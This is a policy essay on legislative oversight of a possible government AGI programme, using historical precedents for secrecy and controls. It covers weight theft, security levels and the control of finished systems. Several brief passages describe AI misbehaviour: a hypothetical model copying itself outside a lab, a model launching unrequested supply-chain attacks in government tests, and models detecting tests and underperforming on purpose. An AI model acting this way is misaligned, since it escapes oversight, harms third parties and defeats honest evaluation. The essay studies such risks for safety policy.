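Chatham House discusses a version of CERN for AI that would study safety and leave others to build advanced models. It could produce tests of how reliably models behave and tools for auditing them. This version would avoid much of what worries Bostrom because it would hold fewer secrets worth stealing, would not have to build models faster than a company, and could do useful work while rivals carried on. It could also adopt Article II almost unchanged, although it might have to withhold some findings, such as new ways of defeating a model's safeguards.

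The laboratory's main difficulty would be getting access to the companies' newest models, and probably to details of how they had trained them. If it copied a model to test it, the risk of theft would return. Some research on how models work internally may not need the newest ones, and staff could do other tests on the companies' own computers. But researchers who worked far from the leading companies might notice new dangers late, and the best of them might prefer jobs where the newest models are.

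Several companies have promised to let selected outsiders examine their models, but Chatham House doubts that these promises will mean much without legal requirements. It cites aerospace, where safety rules require manufacturers to share information. Most of these AI companies are American, so Congress would probably have to pass a law giving an international laboratory access to their models, and could later repeal it.

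## Legislative oversight of secret technology

Officials hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress. Since 1946, Congress has usually passed a public law to authorize secret technology, voted the money and let a few members see details withheld from the rest. It has done this with nuclear weapons and the intelligence agencies, and partly with spy satellites. These cases show how a publicly authorized AGI programme could keep its technical work secret, and what might go wrong.

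### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The War Department wrote the first postwar bill on atomic energy. It would have let military officers help run the programme and imposed long prison terms on scientists who broke its security rules. A House committee at first allowed only one day of hearings, on 9 October 1945, and held a second on 18 October after scientists protested. Scientists from the Manhattan Project went to Washington to fight the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. After months of public hearings and debate, President Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

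The open debate still produced a largely secret programme. McMahon's draft had a section on spreading information, but after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, his committee turned it into a section on controlling information. The final act kept almost everything about designing bombs or making their materials secret unless officials chose to release it.

Five civilians, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, ran the new Atomic Energy Commission. Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to supervise them, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one could send bills to both chambers, where few members knew enough to argue with the committee. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom*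 (1963), judged that it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

The joint committee did some useful work in public, such as its long 1957 hearings on fallout from bomb tests, where scientists disagreed openly about the danger. But it could supervise only what it knew about. When Congress passed the 1946 act, McMahon did not know that Roosevelt had secretly promised Britain a share in atomic work. The act ended most of that cooperation, and Churchill later recalled McMahon telling him that there would have been no such act if senators had seen the agreement.

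Critics also accused the committee of promoting the programme it supervised. In late 1949 the commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, as did three of the five commissioners. McMahon, who by then chaired the joint committee, pressed Truman to overrule them, and Truman did so in January 1950. The public learned of the dispute only because another member of the committee, Senator Edwin Johnson, mentioned it on television. Congress had set up the committee to restrain the commission, but its chairman wanted to go faster than the commission did. He may have been right about the bomb, since the Soviet Union tested its own a few years later.

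The committee was just as keen on nuclear power. The commission had to both promote and regulate reactors, and the committee mostly encouraged the promotion. In 1965 the commission's staff found that a severe reactor accident could be much worse than an earlier study had estimated. The commission told the committee this only in general terms and did not release the work until 1973. Congress moved regulation to a separate agency in 1974. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among several other committees.

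(Overseers can lose secrets too. In January 1953 a physicist left pages from a history of the hydrogen bomb, written by the committee's staff, on a night train to Washington. Investigators never found them.)

### NASA and the spy satellites

In early 1958, after Sputnik, each chamber of Congress set up a temporary committee on space. Eisenhower sent them a bill in April and signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act in July. The act made a civilian agency, NASA, responsible for space activities, except those mainly connected with weapons, military operations or defence, which went to the Pentagon. It also required NASA to publish its work as widely as practicable.

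Five months before he signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, Eisenhower secretly approved Corona, a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and drop its film back to Earth. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force ran it under the name Discoverer and told the public it was a programme of engineering and biological research. One Discoverer flight carried mice. The first 12 flights all failed in some way. In August 1960 a capsule brought back film that covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy flights combined.

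Apollo could be so open partly because of this division. NASA could invite journalists to launches because the spy satellites belonged to other agencies. But the division wasn't complete. The Lunar Orbiter probes, which photographed possible landing sites for Apollo, used a camera adapted from a spy satellite, and NASA did not tell the public where it came from.

Many Americans believed in 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, largely because of photographs from the secret Corona satellites. The Pentagon told the public that autumn that the United States was ahead, but it couldn't show the evidence. An AGI programme might face the same problem if its officials learned secretly that China was behind.

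The secret programme also damaged NASA's credibility. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, NASA announced that one of its weather research planes had gone missing. Days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. A civilian AGI agency that sometimes lied for the intelligence services would struggle to convince people that its safety reports were true.

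Secrecy also weakened control over the satellites' budget. The government did not admit until 1992 that the National Reconnaissance Office existed. Two years later, senators on the intelligence committee complained that the office was building a headquarters for more than $300 million and had not clearly told them the cost. Its officials had disclosed the money piecemeal across the budget. In 1995 newspapers reported that the office had built up more than $1 billion in unspent funds.

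### The intelligence committees

For nearly 30 years after Congress created the CIA in 1947, a few senior members supervised it informally, and some preferred not to know much. In 1975 a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and that several agencies had spied illegally on Americans. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House in 1977. A 1980 law required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", a phrase borrowed from the Atomic Energy Act.

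The committees see far more than other members of Congress. Their yearly bill has a classified annex that lists the funding for each programme. But the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight people: each party's leader in each chamber and each party's senior member on each committee.

Briefing a legislator alone and in secret may provide little oversight. In 2003, officials told Senator Jay Rockefeller about a secret programme that monitored Americans' communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff or a lawyer. He wrote the letter by hand because he couldn't show it to a typist. The public learned of the programme from the *New York Times* more than two years later. A senator briefed alone about a dangerous AI model would probably be in a worse position, because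 the technical evidence would be harder to follow.

Members who do understand a secret may be unable to act on it. Senator Ron Wyden knew that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so. A small number of legislators had known about the bulk collection for years, but Congress did not end it until 2015, after Edward Snowden, a contractor, had revealed it to the public in June 2013.

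Members can reveal secrets in Congress because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say there, and a committee can vote to publish classified material. Members have almost never used these powers against a president's wishes, partly because the agencies might stop sharing information with them.

The committees have done better when they had enough time and staff. The Senate committee spent five years investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners, and in 2014 it published a summary of about 500 pages, which found that the agency had misled Congress and the White House. During the inquiry, CIA officers searched computers that the committee's staff were using. The report was thorough, but the interrogation programme had ended years before it was published. A committee overseeing an AGI programme would need to work much faster.

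A 2007 law requires the director of national intelligence to publish the total spent on national intelligence each year. The first figure was $43.5 billion, and for 2024 it was $76.5 billion, not counting military intelligence. Officials had long argued that the total would help foreign spies, but publishing it has done no obvious harm. Voters can see that spending has grown by three-quarters, but not what the money bought. When Snowden's documents revealed how the 2013 budget was divided, many experts were surprised that the CIA received more than any other agency.

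### Safeguards for a centralized AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* has the most detailed plan for supervising such a project, though it takes no position on whether to have one. Under the plan, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to stop the work. The model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party. The AGI board's decisions would be binding, whereas the nuclear board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject.

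The board would vote before each model was trained, after the first stage of training, before staff started using the model, and before anyone gave it access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead was safe. The project could continue only if well over half the board agreed. According to the plan, people may not yet know how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so the project would probably have to pause.

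Any technician could stop a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. Managers, and eventually the board, would have to approve a longer pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to an independent panel, through a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous. A special inspector general would check whether the project followed its own rules. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the government must publish those reports within 60 days, without the parts that would endanger national security.

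The weak point is that urgent warnings would go to the board, the president's officials and the project's own auditors, but not directly to Congress. If the board and the president agreed to accept a danger, legislators might not learn of it for months. The board might not be independent either. The plan treats the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as another model, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, who said that Trump had given no cause.

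In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden address the separate danger that the programme's own leaders might use AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems doing the same work might obey whoever controlled them. This undermines Aschenbrenner's argument that officers who refuse illegal orders would protect the country from a government that controlled superintelligence.

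Proposed safeguards include training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems so that no small group has them to itself. A classified programme could adopt the first two, but the checks would be less convincing if the programme chose the experts and kept their findings secret. Access for several institutions is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because every additional user could leak information. Congress could be one of those users, and a committee with its own copy of a model would depend less on the programme's account of it.

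### An illustrative authorizing act

The table illustrates a hypothetical US law that sets up a partly classified AGI programme. The law is not anyone's proposal, and the table's figures are invented.

| Item | Published | Seen only by a committee | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | To build an AI system that can do most intellectual work, and the uses the law allows | Designs and training methods | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
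| Cost ceiling | $400 billion over five years, with a total for each year | Spending by site and supplier | Intelligence total since 2007 |
| Responsible officials | A director and five board members, confirmed by the Senate | Who can use or copy the weights | Atomic Energy Commission |
| Stopping conditions | The abilities that force a halt, and the votes needed to resume | The tests and the models' scores | Safety limits for nuclear reactors |
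| Incident counts | The number each quarter, by severity | A full account within a day | Yearly counts of surveillance orders |

The list of permitted uses in the law would matter more than the definition of the programme's goal, because experts would argue about whether any system had met it. If the law allowed only research and defence against cyberattacks, the president would need a new vote from the legislature before using the system to police the internet or attack another country. Without such a list, the programme's purpose could change in secret, as the atomic bomb's target changed from Germany to Japan.

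In the 1990s Congress set a legal limit on the total cost of the B-2, a bomber whose stealth design was classified. A similar cap on an AGI programme would be easier to evade if companies paid for some of the work themselves, so Congress would have to specify in the law whether their money counted towards the cap.

Publishing the stopping conditions would let voters judge how much risk the programme was taking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, publishes a limit for reactor designs, which is less than one large meltdown expected in 10,000 years. The tests should stay secret, because if developers trained a model on the questions, a good score would no longer mean that the model was safe.

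Counts of incidents can mislead. Since 1978, US law has required the government to report how many secret surveillance orders it requests each year. It reported 212 requests for business records in 2012, but the count did not show that a few of these were for the phone records of millions of people. An AGI law would have to define an incident carefully, so that officials could not record a thousand misbehaving copies of a model as one event.

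Suppose a model under test copies itself to a computer outside the laboratory. A technician stops the test, and the committee receives the full record the next day. Four of the board's five members must agree before work resumes. At the end of the quarter, the public learns that the programme had one incident of the most serious kind and halted for six weeks. Voters would know enough to ask their representatives about it, but they would have to rely on the committee to know whether the repair had worked.

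The committee would therefore need staff who could understand the record. Congress closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. The committee would also have to keep its members from becoming advocates for the programme they oversee, as members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. The Senate once limited service on its intelligence committee to eight years for this reason, but dropped the limit in 2004 because members were leaving just as they had learned the subject. For AGI, combining permanent expert staff with limited terms for members might work better.

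### What the White House does now

The US government's current supervision of private AI companies is less open than this hypothetical act would require a secret programme to be. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asked major developers to submit new models for government review 30 days before release, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Officials had 60 days to decide how the reviews would work, but the 1 August deadline passed without an announcement.

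Days later, White House officials described the new framework to a handful of companies and said they would not publish it, Semafor reported in *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that companies left out of the meeting might not join the voluntary scheme, because they knew too little about it. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

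Semafor's *View* points out that nobody approves medicines by secret methods, but it also gives an argument for secrecy. The reviews could show the government early what new models can do in cyberattacks, which it would reasonably want to hide from other countries. That justifies hiding the test results, and perhaps the tests themselves, but it is a poor reason to hide who must submit a model, who reviews it and what happens if it fails.

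The government's testing centre has become less open too. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre, a division of the Commerce Department with $10 million a year in funding, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests the centre as a source of experts for its proposed board. That board would now be harder to present as independent.

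In September, six AI developers signed a safety accord with Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. The text is public, but the accord is voluntary and Congress had no part in it.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* reports that Clayton said they had 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Their report is therefore due around February 2027. By mid-October the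 force had started work and told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy and isn't known to be building anything, but putting an intelligence chief in charge may affect how much the public learns. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a report that the intelligence agencies want a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Those agencies answer to committees that mostly meet in secret. Trump's announcement, reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), mentions neither Congress nor a budget. If the government started an AGI programme inside this structure, the programme would begin without a law specifically authorizing it, as the Genesis Mission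 did.

### Congress since the elections

Before the November 2026 elections, Congress mostly left AI to the president. When the companies signed the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will take control on 3 January 2027.

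Senators disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate committee in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to support a select committee. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, wanted a joint committee of both chambers. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* also quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, as saying that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense".

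The Center for American Progress argues for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* because it sees an urgent danger in AI systems that do AI research. Such a committee could follow a fast-moving subject now divided among many committees. But Van Hollen lost the leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the idea. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming House committee leaders are also lobbying against a select panel to protect their powers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy faced less of this opposition because few members in 1946 had an established claim to the subject.

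A recent dispute shows how divided responsibility can leave a relevant committee out of an inquiry. In early December, congressional investigators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy and about how advanced chips had reached China. The House Intelligence Committee was absent. Its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, blamed the committee's Republican chairman for keeping it out, and said its regular secret briefings made it especially well placed to ask about the chips (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

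House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and investigate the causes of AI incidents, but a caucus is informal and cannot compel testimony. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to require audits of AI systems that help build new ones and more reporting of safety incidents. Either requirement could later apply to a government programme as well as to companies. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

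No such bill had become law by early December. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds some bipartisan support for measures as strong as mandatory off switches, but expects divided government to make the outcome uncertain. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. Democrats would need 11 more votes in the Senate and about 31 more in the House to override a veto.

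Creating a committee would be easier, because the president cannot veto how Congress organizes itself. The House could set up its own by a simple majority in January. A Senate or joint committee would probably need the support of at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster.

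## Where military value and easy copying break the comparison

Congress could authorize an AGI programme as openly as it authorized Apollo. How much the programme could then publish depends on how AGI differs from a Moon rocket, a DNA sequence or a particle collider. Some differences make publishing results risky, while others make it hard to set honest milestones or keep the finished system under the law.

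### Copying

Anyone who stole Apollo's drawings would still have had to build the rocket. NASA had published much of the Space Shuttle's design, and Soviet engineers studied the Shuttle closely, but their version, Buran, first flew in 1988, seven years after the American one. The atomic bomb was also hard to copy. Soviet spies had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by mid-1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until August 1949, largely because it first had to make the plutonium.

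A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. The thief then needs only computers to run it and the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, which RAND (2024) says might be possible to work out from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words.

The need for chips still limits what a thief gains. A state with a tenth as many chips as the programme could run only about a tenth as many copies, which would matter a lot if AGI were used mainly to do research in bulk. The stolen model would also go out of date. But some uses need few copies, such as finding a flaw in one important piece of software.

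RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns. Attackers have already used most of these methods against other targets. RAND also defined five levels of security.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers |
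| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the measures in level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Public evidence can't settle this, because states rarely reveal their best attacks.

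The leading companies seem well short of the top levels. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The claim came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it. If it is right, a determined government could probably steal either company's weights.

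The defenders' main advantage is that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, whereas an answer to a question takes a few kilobytes. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the only link out of the building carries 100 kilobytes a second. That link could carry about 17,000 words of answers a second, enough for a few hundred users at once, but a thief would need 231 days to send the weights through it. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits too. Some considered them extremely useful, while others said they would be ineffective and would hinder legitimate work.

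Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) worked with security staff from leading AI companies to draft a plan for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in sealed-off parts of a network with no outside connections, and staff would carry large files between buildings on encrypted drives. These restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, but aren't sure that private employers can vet their staff well enough without the government.

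A model is easier to protect once it has finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 buildings that would run models but not train them, and concludes that they can already be built with proven technology. Their few connections and fixed software would suit a defence ministry better than the general public.

Training methods are harder to guard than weights, because a researcher can carry an idea out of the building in her head. They are also valuable. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is equivalent to nearly tripling the available computing power every year. The paper recommends compartmentalization as the main defence, but acknowledges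 that it would restrict researchers' daily work more than guarding the weights would. Szilard complained of the same restriction in the Manhattan Project.

Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) said that six Chinese firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is a problem for Chessen and Martell's plan to spread AI through the whole economy, because a programme serving millions of customers will struggle to tell which are collecting answers for a rival.

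Easy copying mainly threatens open results. An AGI programme could not post its weights online every night, as the Human Genome Project did with its sequence, without giving them to every rival. But it could publish its legal goal and total budget, which would be of little use to a thief. It could also publish most of its security rules and hide only the details of how each site applied them. Thiergart and colleagues published their security rules, and the US standards agency released a draft on protecting AI data centres in August 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

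### Military value

Some of Apollo's technology was useful for missiles, but the landing itself had no military use. AI models already have military uses that nobody specifically designed them for. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. The 2025 version of those rules reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

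The UK government's AI Security Institute ran simulated tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards and distribute the altered model.

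Mathematical discoveries can be sensitive too. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, called the threat "significant" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*), though a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies said it was not immediate or widespread. Outsiders can't judge how important the discoveries are. An official would not name the companies (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

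The government published the warning and told people to move to stronger encryption, but kept the discoveries secret, much as Fermi withheld his graphite measurements. There is good reason to keep such a method secret even after everyone has upgraded, because intelligence agencies store encrypted messages they hope to read later, and new encryption doesn't protect messages already copied.

Chessen and Martell call it "dangerous and misguided" to see AGI as a "wonder weapon" that would give its owner a decisive advantage simply by existing. They expect it to be a general-purpose technology. The events of 2026 partly support them. The encryption discoveries came from companies that make general products, and the remedy is a software upgrade that civilians need as much as soldiers do. Models have succeeded in simulated attacks, but that is far short of disarming a nuclear power, and nothing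 a model has done in public supports Aschenbrenner's stronger claim that a few months' lead could decide a war.

China's government takes the military uses seriously, though. In September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

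Because AGI would be useful for everything, an AGI programme would also be harder to run openly. The same model might design medicines and break codes, so a government could not separate civilian and military work as easily as the United States separated Apollo from its spy satellites. It would have to decide which individual results were safe to publish, and keep new methods of attack and some test scores secret. The programme's authorizing law and total cost could still be public, as they are for the F-35.

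### An uncertain finish line

A programme that promised AGI by 2030 could claim success early by choosing an easy definition, or put off its own failure by choosing a harder one. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model might meet that definition years before meeting the much stricter one used by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

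This dispute could affect OpenAI and Microsoft financially, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. According to press reports in 2024, the companies had privately defined AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built it. Officials running a government programme would have similar conflicts of interest. A president might want to announce AGI before an election, and a director who needed another year of funding might prefer to say it was still a year away.

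Congress could use a named test instead, but tests go out of date. In December 2024 an OpenAI model scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure general reasoning. The organisers' target for their main prize was 85 per cent. They said the model was not AGI, and have since released two harder versions of the test. This was reasonable because they had never promised that a high score would prove AGI, but a programme that replaced its test after passing it would appear to be changing its goal.

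The lack of an agreed end point doesn't affect a programme's legal authority or budget, except that Congress may find it hard to stop funding it. The best remedy is probably to copy the Human Genome Project, which defined in advance what would count as finished. An AGI programme could promise a system that does a list of specific jobs to a stated standard, and leave open whether that system counts as AGI.

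### The danger of succeeding

A failure of the first Moon landing would have killed at most three volunteers, whereas an AGI programme could endanger everyone by succeeding. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic, and that it could happen before training finished.

Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In a safety review published in 2008, CERN answered that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with even more energy for billions of years. Physicists at Los Alamos had similarly calculated before the first nuclear test that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Both groups could rely on well-understood physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory of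 what a model more capable than any before it will do, so a public safety review of such a model would rest on much weaker evidence.

A deadline makes this danger worse because it encourages managers to accept weak evidence. In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The immediate cause was foam that had damaged the wing during launch. But the investigators also found that NASA had been under pressure to finish the core of the space station by 19 February 2004, and that managers had a screen saver counting down to that date. They concluded that the schedule had influenced how managers treated earlier foam strikes.

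Keeping the deadline secret would not remove the pressure to meet it. Groves pushed to test the first atomic bomb in July 1945 so that Truman would know the result when he met Stalin at Potsdam, and the test happened the day before the conference opened. Fear of China could put the same pressure on a classified AGI programme. A public date adds the risk of embarrassment, but it also lets outsiders see that managers are in a hurry.

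For these reasons, safety conditions might make better milestones than dates. The programme would announce what it had to establish before training a more powerful model, and would not start training until it had. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also recommends that technical staff report on dangerous abilities at least every quarter, whenever a listed ability appears, and each time "effective compute", which counts both computing power and better methods, grows by a set amount. In 2025 OpenAI's rules required tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI would have to test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

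A safety condition depends on the test used to check it. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and may deliberately perform badly or hide how they would behave elsewhere, so a programme could meet every published condition and still be dangerous. Conditions without dates might also let a programme drift for years. To limit this, it could set deadlines for work that is fairly safe to hurry, such as finishing a secure data centre, and leave the training of each new model undated.

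### Control of the finished system

For military value, the atomic bomb is a better comparison than the civilian megaprojects. A Moon landing gave the president no new power over anyone, the Human Genome Project gave its sequence to the world, and the discovery of the Higgs boson gave CERN's director little power. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express authority. Congress put the weapons in civilian hands in 1946, but its law let the president transfer them to the armed forces, which held most of them by the end of the 1950s. Congress's public decision about who would build the bombs therefore left presidents to decide who would hold them and when to use them.

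An AGI programme could follow every law while it built the system and still leave a president with enormous power. Congress could list the permitted uses, but it would have to find out whether officials ignored the list. Courts might not help either, because someone harmed by a secret use of AGI could have trouble proving it. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the people suing could not prove that the government had spied on them.

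*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes letting the president halt training at any time. The data centre would have no outside connection, so the president would have to send the order through a designated member of staff. This is a useful protection against accidents, but not against a president who wants to misuse the system. The plan's main protection against such misuse is its expert board, which would be weak if the president could easily dismiss its members.

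Technical controls could be stronger than rules. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons so that a crew can't use one without authorization. Those locks enforce the president's control, whereas Forethought's proposal to divide encrypted AGI weights among several governments would limit it. A national version might divide the weights among the executive, Congress and the courts, though judges and legislators would be badly placed to approve urgent uses.

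The problem of control affects open legal authority, while the other differences leave it mostly intact. Voters may approve an AGI programme and later find that they had no say in what it was for. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* advises leaders to plan from the beginning how they would use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. The paper allows that this may be impossible and, in that case, recommends putting diplomacy ahead of the advantage. Congress could require the programme to publish such a plan before approving any funding.

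### What a programme could still publish

Apollo's public authorizing law and published yearly budget would carry over to an AGI programme almost unchanged, but its fixed date for success would not. The Human Genome Project's practice of releasing data daily would suit some safety research but not model weights or the most valuable training methods. CERN's duty to publish would need exceptions for anything that would help an attacker.

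A programme can publish its budget and still keep its model weights secret, but a detailed budget would help rivals estimate what its models can do. Suppose Congress published a line giving a single site $10 billion for chips this year. At $50,000 for each installed chip, the site would have 200,000 chips. If each did 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second for 100 days, they could train a model with about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which is above the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. A rival could compare that figure with what companies use and estimate roughly how capable the model would be. The estimate could be well off if the programme had better methods than the companies, since a year's progress in methods can be worth almost three times as many chips. A rival would learn far less from a five-year total for the whole programme, because nobody outside would know how much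 went on chips, buildings or staff, or when.

Schedules can reveal similar information. If the programme published the date of a training run, a rival would know when to expect a new model and when to try hardest to steal it. But hiding the construction of a large data centre would achieve little, because satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines.

Announcing a test score reveals little if companies have already published similar scores, but a lot if the programme is far ahead. Its managers might then be tempted to stop announcing scores, and rivals could notice the silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission and found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He wrote to Stalin, warning that they were probably building a bomb.

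## How rival states respond to open and secret programmes

Secrecy can alert a rival, as it did when Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing in Western journals and wrote to Stalin. Chessen and Martell expect a public, peaceful AGI programme to reassure China, and warn that copying the Manhattan Project could start a militarized race. But rivals may try to reach a publicly announced goal first, and published results may enable them to do so.

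### The Soviet response to Apollo

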